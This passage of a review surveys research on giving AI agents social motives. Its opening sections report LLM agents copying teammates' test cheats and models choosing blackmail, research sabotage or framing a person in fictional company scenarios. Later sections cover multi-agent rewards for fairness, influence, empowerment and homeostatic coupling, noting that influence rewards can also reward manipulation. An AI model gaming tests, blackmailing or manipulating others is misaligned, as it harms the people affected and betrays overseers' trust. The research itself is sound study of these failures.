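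But 68% is still a large share, and a teammate's cheat provides a working method as well as a sign of approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to look for a sense of permission. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission to cheat), agents who saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those who saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this adds little to the evidence from behaviour.

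The effect partly carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

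Because the models' parameters never changed, approval affected how these agents acted on their existing motives and did not give them a lasting new one. The result is still important for judging how training on approval works. The agents had a clear rule and usually kept it when alone, but most dropped it at the first sign that the system would accept a violation. An honest teammate who named the faulty test and repeated the rule could hold the cheating rate to 20% when the record did not label the cheat. When the record had marked the cheat as accepted, the rate was 82% despite the same warning.

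Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 held out, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. One model's good record on one kind of task is not enough to show what produced it.

### Teaching reasons and character

Some developers try to give a model values directly, by training it on text about the character they want it to have. Anthropic describes Claude's intended character in a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version consisted mainly of short rules for choosing the better of two responses. These rules were drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the current version favours broad values and judgement over rigid rules, and contains arguments, addressed to Claude, for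 each of its values.

Anthropic argues for this approach partly by distinguishing caring from complying. In Claude's constitution, it warns that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Claude might draw the wider lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person's needs. This is a claim about generalisation, like Byrnes's, and researchers can test it.

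*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4. The model played an AI in a fictional company that could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did one of these things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then prompted the model to discuss its ethics and values in its responses, and trained it on those responses. The rate fell to about 3%, although the AI behaved equally well in both sets of examples.

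In a third set of examples, quite unlike the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. After training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice, the model misbehaved in about 1% of cases. It did as well as when it was trained on 85 million tokens of reasoned responses to dilemmas the AI itself faced. Almost all of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

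These results support the constitution's approach, because training on advice to other people changed how the model behaved when it faced temptation itself. They don't show that the model cares about anyone. The researchers also found that before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on the role it was playing.

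Smaller experiments also found that explanations help. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) taught small models three behaviours, including concern for animal welfare where relevant, and found that each transferred better when the training included the reason for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour, and the models adopted different values. What a model has read can therefore affect what it learns from an example, much as permission to cheat affects what it learns from cheating.

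It is less clear whether such values survive later rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar method, training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. It reports that the effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and did not extend to more realistic tests. The two studies used different models, documents and later training. Khursheed and colleagues describe Anthropic's later training as reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which would have rewarded much the same conduct as the documents encouraged.

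Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when later rewards oppose the character. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a constitution with five rules. Three were about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming a test. The researchers included the other two, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, because they could easily measure whether the model had adopted them. The model learned these preferences almost perfectly. The researchers then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

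After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while models with character training did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the two were about level. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts held the rate of harmful answers to 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule did not cause the early delay. Rewards for cheating on coding tasks also overcame the rule against gaming tests, although the models with character training still cheated less on written tasks unlike those in the training.

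Character training had a clearer effect on how the models justified their answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". After the same reward training, the original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem. The character-trained models still reasoned about their rules, but the reward determined what they did.

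Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, and found that the reasons made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but the study tested only a narrow range of reasons. One constitution gave none, and another said only that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. None asked the model to care about the person who might be harmed.

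## Rewards for fairness, influence and mutual understanding

Developers who train a language model on approval keep control of the reward. Researchers who study small groups of simulated agents often write a social term into each agent's reward function instead. The agent's own program then computes a reward based on how much reward the others get, how they respond to the agent, whether it can see them, or how many options they have.

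### Two games about apples

Much of the evidence comes from two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which five agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only the squares around it. It can also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a river some distance away stays fairly clean. Waste keeps building up in the river, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clear it earns nothing for doing so. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain. In one version, the chance that an empty square grows a new apple at each step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so greedy agents can permanently strip an area of apples.

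Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas. Ordinary learners rewarded only for their own apples tend to leave the river dirty in Cleanup and to overharvest in Harvest.

### A share in others' reward

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how to divide resources between themselves and others. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), some people try to maximise their own outcome, while others try to maximise the group's outcome, other people's outcomes, or the gap between their own outcome and everyone else's.

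The simplest way to give an agent such a preference is to have it maximise a weighted sum of its own reward and its partner's, as under a contract to transfer rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided. They expressed the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

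The agent then maximises

U = r − w·|θ_target − θ|

where r is its own reward from apples and w sets the strength of the social term. If an agent earns 1 and the others average 1, the angle is 45°. It is 0° if the agent earns everything and 90° if the others do. McKee and colleagues call agents with these three targets prosocial, individualistic and altruistic.

The social term depends on the proportions between rewards, not their amounts. For an agent with a target of 45°, the penalty is zero whether everyone has one apple or ten, and only r differs. An agent with a target of 0° is called "individualistic", but its reward falls whenever the others eat. An agent indifferent to them would have w = 0.

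McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They scored equality from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
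| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists earned far more in total than the other uniform populations, but a few agents took most of it. Although every agent wanted the others to have the apples, some agents had to eat them, so most worked for the group while a few specialised in eating. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar pattern when they rewarded agents for everyone's apples. In Cleanup, whenever such a group scored more than 20 in total, at least one agent scored zero or less.

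McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of mixed populations, whose median rewards were also higher. Their design only partly supports this. They trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the average target and the variety of targets changed together. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

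The evidence that the social term changed individual behaviour is better. In the two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. They also cleared more waste and left for the river while apples were still in view.

### Penalties for having less and for having more

A second kind of reward makes inequality itself unpleasant. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games give money away and punish cheats. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. With N players, agent i receives

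Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt. Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, each agent compares running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes envy weigh 100 times as much as guilt. Suppose one player has 3 points and the other has 1. Guilt lowers the first player's score only from 3 to 2.9, while envy lowers the second player's from 1 to 1 − 5 × 2 = −9. If the envious player gives up 1 point to fine the other 50, its score rises to −2.35, because it is no longer behind and guilt about being 47 points ahead subtracts only 2.35. The formula therefore rewards punishment immediately,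 even though the fine brings the envious player no apples.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy mainly in Harvest. In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group felt guilt, two of them came to clear large amounts of waste regularly. Clearing waste gives the others more to eat, and a guilty agent soon learns that this narrows the gap between its rewards and theirs. Envy did not help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined those that overharvested, and they learned to hold back. Hughes and colleagues describe this cooperation as grossly inefficient because the group lost so much to fines.

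They argue that these penalties help largely because they come early. Overharvesting brings apples now but scarcity only much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Envy and guilt arise as soon as one agent has more than another. Delaying the penalties removed the benefit, which is good evidence for this explanation.

Some smaller games show the agents' learned preferences more directly. In one, an agent could press a button that moved all its uneaten apples into another agent's room. Selfish learners had no reason to press it, since they could only lose apples, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, though they gained nothing themselves. The guilt and envy terms had both created preferences that went beyond the agent's own apples, but only the preference created by guilt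 was kind.

Guilt also leaves an agent open to exploitation. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group had it, because a selfish agent can eat while guilty agents clean.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' reward with concern for equality in a single formula:

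u = (α·r_self^ρ + (1 − α)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and lower values of ρ mean more concern for equality. Suppose the weights are equal and the agent must choose between a split of 9 and 1 and a split of 4 and 4. With ρ = 1, the formula is a plain average, so the agent prefers the unequal split, which scores 5 rather than 4. With ρ = −1, the unequal split scores 1.8 and the equal split still scores 4, so the agent prefers the equal split.

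Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the rewards following an action rather than those already received, so an agent clearing waste could get credit for apples that others ate later. In both Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and their earnings were more equal.

### Rewarding influence

All the rewards described so far require an agent to know what the others earn. A simulator can supply this information, but outside a simulator an agent would have to guess it. Jaques and colleagues looked for a social reward that depends only on what others do, and gave their agents a bonus for changing one another's choices.

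To compute the bonus, an agent asks how its partner would have acted if it had done something else. It averages the partner's probabilities over all the actions it might have taken, then measures how far the partner's actual probabilities depart from that average:

c = Σ p(b | a) × ln[p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here a is the agent's own action, and the sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. With several partners, the agent adds up the results. The total reward is a weighted sum of this bonus and the reward from apples.

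Suppose a partner cooperates with probability 0.9 after action A and 0.5 after action B, and the agent is equally likely to take either. On average the partner cooperates with probability 0.7, so action A earns

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

Rewards are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Action B earns 0.087 even though it makes cooperation less likely than average. The average reward for the two actions, about 0.102, is the mutual information between the agents' actions, or how much can be learned about one agent's action from the other's. Jaques and colleagues therefore describe influence as a social form of empowerment.

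The calculation doesn't depend on which of the partner's actions is good. If the partner cooperated with probability 0.1 after action A and 0.5 after action B, action A would again earn 0.116, this time for making the partner less likely to cooperate. The reward is also the same whether the agent influences its partner with useful information or with a trick. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in a non-cooperative way.

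In their experiments, the influence reward usually helped. In one test, an agent could open a box in which another agent was trapped or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish learners never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward did so in 88% of runs. The reward can explain this apparent rescue, because a trapped agent has few choices to influence and freeing it creates opportunities for reward. The test did not include a case in which trapping a free agent would have earned more.

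In Cleanup, one influential agent learned to move only when going after an apple. Other agents could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see, so they had a reason to watch it.

Jaques and colleagues also gave agents a separate channel for sending symbols and rewarded senders for influencing others through it. Listeners chose their actions only to earn apples, so they could ignore useless messages. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Being able to ignore messages protects listeners only over repeated contact, because a sender that misleads them loses its influence gradually and could still succeed with a lie in a single meeting.

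In a third version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needed access to their programs. The table lists the groups' total rewards.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Apples and inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
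| Influence estimated from the agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

Agents given any version of the influence reward did better than agents rewarded only for collecting apples, but no version beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues excluded from the Harvest totals any runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the remaining agents had one fewer competitor and did misleadingly well.

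*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) later reported less favourable results for influence. It compared several rewards using the same learning method and up to a million steps of training. In Cleanup, agents with social value orientations did best, and influence did about as well as ordinary curiosity, which has no social content. In Harvest, the differences among these rewards were small. A million steps may have been too few for influence, since Jaques and colleagues phased in their reward over tens or hundreds of millions. Even so, the result casts doubt on how much of the benefit comes from influencing others rather than from having something to explore.

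### Seeking others out

An agent that learns to predict others but can see only its surroundings may improve its predictions by going somewhere empty, where nothing changes. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, countered this with a reward for keeping other agents in view. The reward grows with the number of recent steps on which the agent saw another agent. A multiplier increases it when the agent's returns fall or when it predicts others' actions poorly. They took the idea from evidence that people seek information about others more actively when they feel they are losing control.

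One test of the reward used a game with two agents and three coloured landmarks. Each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour but cannot see that colour, so it depends on messages from its partner. Scores are negative distances, so a score closer to zero is better. Agents with a model of their partner scored −17.39. Adding the influence reward improved the score to −17.18, and adding the new reward with its multiplier improved it to −16.64. Agents with no model of their partner gained almost nothing from staying close, which suggests that staying close helped by improving prediction. Most of the gain went to the partner, which received clearer directions.

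Understanding others helped the agents pursue the goals they already had, but did not make them kind. In a foraging game, some apples were light enough for one agent to lift and others needed two. When the partner was selfish and most apples were light, the reward for understanding others helped the agent recognise this early and take more for itself. When the partner was altruistic, the reward improved the partner's results as well.

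### Wanting to be understood

Frank Förster complained that computer scientists had overlooked the pleasure of joint engagement, but he did not offer a formula for it. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) proposes several. The paper suggests that people evolved a drive to understand others and to be understood by them, even when this brings no other benefit. As part of the evidence, it cites a baby's distress when its mother suddenly holds her face still.

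They tested the idea in a simulation of an experiment that psychologists run with people. Two agents move around a circle and feel a buzz whenever they cross the other agent, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a fixed distance. Both feel the buzz when they meet, but when one crosses the other's shadow, only that one feels it. The agents therefore have to tell a responsive partner from a moving object by touch alone.

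Fernando and colleagues first tried curiosity, rewarding agents for surprises where they had expected to predict well. The agents showed no overall preference for each other, because they could find surprises in objects too. The researchers then tried three rewards for mutual responsiveness:

- Imitation: an agent earned reward when a pattern of contact it had produced came back to it a few steps later, or when it repeated a pattern it had felt.
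- Influence and impressionability: it earned reward when its recent actions carried more information about what it felt next, and when what it felt carried more information about its next actions.
- Anticipation: the second reward stayed in place, but each agent's actions took effect two steps late, so it had to act before it could react.

With each of these rewards, the agents spent more time in contact with each other than with objects or shadows. An object cannot imitate or respond, so contact with it earns little reward.

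In a further test, the first agent earned 1 for every step the second spent in a particular half of the circle and lost 1 for every step it spent in the other half. Only the first agent had information on which half was correct, and the second earned nothing for being in either. With the social rewards, the first agent learned to lead the second to the correct half by interacting with it, but this worked much less well when the researchers removed the reward for being influenced. The second agent did not cooperate without the social rewards.

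This experiment connects the two routes to social behaviour, because the second agent's built-in reward for interaction gives the first agent a way to reward it from outside. The first agent can offer or withhold interaction, much as a parent can offer or withhold praise. It can also steer the second agent this way, and the second agent's reward does not depend on whether it is being guided or manipulated.

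The agents may not want to be understood, since their rewards measure patterns of touch, and a partner can respond in a regular way without understanding anything. Fernando and colleagues note that each pair trained together and probably would not interact as well with new partners.

### Protecting an agent's options

Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future, can also be used to help others without knowing what they want. For example, a helper could earn reward for opening several doors for another agent without guessing which one that agent would use.

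Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the measure to agents that get in one another's way. For each agent, they calculate

empowerment = max I(future state; own actions)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over the ways the agent might choose its actions. Other agents' actions count as noise that blurs the connection. An egoistic agent acts to increase its own empowerment, and an altruistic one acts to increase that of a chosen partner. The agents do not learn by trial and error. They calculate from a model of the physics which action would raise the measure.

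In one simulation, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together. If one pendulum was altruistic, its partner could swing upright even with a motor that would otherwise be too weak.

The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally turn to match their neighbours. As they line up, each loses control over its own direction. Egoistic agents resisted this and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 whose members all served one leader, the followers gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. They lined up with one another while the leader moved against them.

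Helping one agent can also harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes to increase a user's empowerment while a bystander shares the space. Moving a box out of the user's way may put it in the bystander's way. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so crowding alone does not explain the loss.

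One response, which Heitzig and Potham propose in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), is for a robot to promote the combined long-term power of all the people it affects, measured by the goals they are able to achieve. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes empowerment beyond small simulations, using a person's empowerment as a training signal for assistants built on language models. But a standard empowerment measure counts a door that opens onto a cliff as one more option, so a person's empowerment can increase without making them better off.

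### How intrinsic these motives are

The agent's own program can compute all of these rewards, which makes them built-in. They are less clearly intrinsic, because a designer has to decide which inputs represent another agent and what about that agent should matter. The rewards differ in what information the agent needs and in whether it can increase its reward by harming others.

| Reward | What the agent must know | Can it rise when another agent is worse off? |
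|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | Everyone's rewards | Yes, if the others have more than the agent's target allows |
| Guilt | Everyone's rewards | No |
| Envy | Everyone's rewards | Yes |
| Influence | Others' actions, and how they would have acted otherwise | Yes, if the harm changes what they do |
| Keeping others in view | Whether another agent is visible | Yes, if the harm keeps them nearby |
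| Mutual responsiveness | Its own actions and sensations | Yes, if the harm makes them respond more |
| A partner's empowerment | How both agents' actions affect the partner's future | Yes, if the partner keeps its options or the harm falls on a bystander |

Designers also tune most of these motives to the task. McKee and colleagues set the strength of their social term to the value that gave altruistic groups the highest total reward. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the best average target for a mixed group was 75° in Cleanup and 15° in Harvest. Nobody resets a person's concern for fairness before each activity to improve the group's results, though it may vary with circumstances. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) accordingly treats inequity aversion, prosocial rewards and influence as forms of reward shaping that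 transform agents' payoffs. These rewards are shaping only in the loose sense, because they can change which policy is best.

Group scores are poor evidence of an agent's motives, because an agent that clears waste from the river may value the apples others get or may simply have a reward for cleaning. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model each agent as weighing its own welfare against that of others. They found that observing an agent in different groups let them reliably separate its own rewards from its altruism. For example, an agent that cleans just as much when no others are there to eat the apples probably isn't cleaning for their benefit.

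## Making another's need register as one's own

An apple in Cleanup or Harvest is worth 1 to the agent that eats it, whether that agent is starving or full. Animals value food according to how much they need it, and some researchers have built artificial agents that do the same. In homeostatic coupling, they link two of these agents so that one agent's hunger counts partly as the other's. Unlike inequity aversion, which compares what agents have, this coupling responds to how far the partner is from having enough.

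### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward function. Each internal variable hᵢ has an ideal value, its set point hᵢ*. The agent's drive measures how far all its variables are from their set points:

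D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the agent moves away from a set point. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose energy is the only variable and the drive is the square of the shortfall. A meal that restores 1 unit is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an agent 3 units short, and 1 to an agent 1 unit short. To an agent already at its set point, it is worth −1, because too much energy is also a deviation.

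Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set point, as long as it discounts the future. The rewards add up to

total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it can earn more only by keeping its later drive low. Without discounting, the factor 1 − γ is zero, and an agent that will recover by the end has no reason to avoid starving in the meantime. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless. Here, though, the drive is the agent's only source of reward, so complete cancellation would leave it with no motive.

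The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable in the body, and Keramati and Gutkin left social rewards for future work. One solution is coupling, which uses the variables in somebody else's body.

### Adding a partner's shortfall

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one can reach it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) presents a minimal simulation of this situation, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extends it. One agent, the possessor, can either eat food or pass it to a partner that cannot get food on its own. Each agent has high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

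The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so recovering is worth 2.94. Coupling adds the partner's drive to the possessor's, with a weight w of 0.5:

D = D_possessor + w·D_partner

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, an expected loss of 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing by passing, so eating is better. With coupling, the partner's recovery is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the possessor, so passing is better. If both agents are low, eating is worth 2.94 and passing 1.47, so a possessor that looks one step ahead feeds itself first.

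Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor, with 20 runs of each.

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Coupled to it | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

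Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference by itself because the possessor's reward did not depend on it. The partner's collapse also ended the possessor's episode, but this gave a well-fed possessor no indirect motive to help. Under this reward function, a well-fed agent gains nothing from a longer episode, in which it can only get hungry and recover.

In two larger worlds, again only coupled agents learned to help. Energy in both varied continuously around a set point of 0, and the drive was the square of the energy. In one world, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the second, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it. Accidents occasionally immobilized a healthy agent in this way, leaving it about 300 steps to live.

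Squaring the shortfall makes helping depend on how hungry each agent is. A portion of food adds 0.1 to an agent's energy, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. Feeding a partner at −0.7 is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 × (0.49 − 0.36) = 6.5 to a coupled agent. Eating the portion is worth 3 to an agent at −0.2, so it does better to give the food away, but 9 to an agent at −0.5, which does better to eat it.

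### Reading need from outward signs

In those experiments, the simulator gave the coupled agent its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then replaced it with an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy, much as a face might show hunger. Both agents have the same network. The possessor learns to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applies this inference to its partner's. Its drive becomes D_possessor + 0.5 × the partner's estimated drive.

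In the corridor, coupled possessors that had learned to read expressions kept both agents alive for an average of 2,147 steps, or more than 2,600 if they also received information about the partner as input. Possessors with this input but no coupling kept both alive for only about 350 steps. A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food lasts 333 steps, so these possessors were in effect letting it starve.

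Coupled possessors with a random, untrained decoder still kept the pair alive for between 1,100 and 1,600 steps on average, though with very wide margins of error. This did not happen in the simpler food-sharing world. The result remains unexplained, though Yoshida and Man suggest that the continuous energy scale may be responsible.

An agent can judge the other's hunger by analogy with its own here because both express hunger in exactly the same way. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) relies on a similar assumption. Its agent estimates another's expected reward by imagining itself in the other's place, and a "selfishness" setting determines how much that estimate counts. Either agent could badly misjudge a partner unlike itself. For example, a robot that stays still when its battery is full might assume that a person too weak to move is content.

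### One portion of food and two hungry agents

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested coupling in a smaller agent that plans but does not learn. It simulates the possible courses of action and chooses the one that leads to the best predicted internal state. Its distress includes its partner's shortfall, weighted by a coupling strength λ:

d_coupled = d_self + λ·d_other

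This coupled distress affects the agent's valence (how good its condition is), its arousal and its "body-budget error". The agent scores each plan as

2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × salience − 0.4 × body-budget error

where salience measures how strongly a state persists in the agent's internal loop.

In the simplest test, the agent has an energy of 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and there is one portion of food. If the agent eats the food, it ends with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. The agent switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. The table shows how much each part of the score favours passing over eating.

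| Part of the score | No coupling | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | +0.150 | +0.208 |
| Salience | 0 | 0 |
| Body-budget error | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| Total | −0.400 | +0.077 |

The coupling threshold is high because the agent is hungry too, and the portion would give it as much energy as it would give its partner. Yoshida and Man's possessor needed less coupling because it was often well fed and risked little by giving.

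Coupling affects valence most. But even at a coupling of 0.95, valence and body-budget error favour eating, and arousal outweighs them, so the agent passes. Most of arousal's advantage for passing, 0.150 out of 0.208, is present without any coupling. The agent's generosity therefore depends partly on a design feature unrelated to the partner.

Sanyal also placed the agent in a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. Without coupling, the agent fetched the food and ate it, even when it had access to the partner's state. With coupling, it delivered the food at the ninth of 18 steps. The partner finished with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent finished with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

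Sanyal then disrupted the coupled agent in two ways. The agent stopped helping when the coupling was switched off, and also when the channel was given an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. It kept helping after a sham operation that changed nothing. The agent was therefore responding to its partner's actual condition and not merely to an extra input.

The agent did not always help, even when coupling was strong. When living and moving used little energy, it helped at every coupling strength tested from 0.25 to 1. Under medium and heavy metabolic loads, which changed this energy use and the energy in the food, it did not help at any strength.

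### Whether coupling is a reward by another name

In Sanyal's account, the partner's distress alters the agent's own regulation before the agent starts to plan, and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. Sanyal therefore argues that this is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". Yoshida and Man (2024), by contrast, put their coupling term "in the individual's reward function".

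For Yoshida and Man's agents, the two descriptions are mathematically the same. Reward is β times the fall in total drive, where β is a constant, and the total drive is a sum, so the reward splits into two parts:

reward = β × (fall in own drive) + wβ × (fall in partner's drive)

The second part is w times the reward that the partner would receive for the same recovery. A designer could add this term as a prosocial bonus without referring to homeostasis, and the learning algorithm would receive the same rewards at the same times. This kind of coupling is therefore a built-in social reward.

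A reward for reducing a partner's need differs from a bonus for the act of giving, because its value falls as the partner recovers. Keramati and Gutkin studied a bonus similar to the one for giving to explain overeating. With a squared drive, adding a fixed reward T to every portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), so the agent keeps eating after it has had enough. A fixed reward for handing over food could likewise lead a helper to overfeed its partner.

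Sanyal's case is less simple. One part of the score is effectively a welfare term. Body-budget error equals coupled distress and has a weight of −0.4, so each unit of the partner's shortfall directly lowers the score by 0.4λ. But the partner's need does not have a fixed weight in the score as a whole. If it did, the advantage of passing would rise linearly from −0.400 at no coupling to 0.077 at a coupling of 0.95, and would reach zero at about 0.80 instead of 0.91.

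Coupling also affects the agent's estimate of its own energy. In Sanyal's equations, more distress lowers the energy the agent predicts it will have. The actual level then exceeds the prediction by a wider margin, which pushes the agent's estimate up. A bonus added to the final score would not have this side effect.

Even so, the score depends on the partner's condition, and a programmer could reproduce it with a complicated enough reward function. The lesion tests cannot distinguish coupling from an explicit welfare bonus, because deleting the bonus would also stop the helping and leave everything else working. A better test would compare the coupled agent with one that has such a bonus, in situations where the two should act differently.

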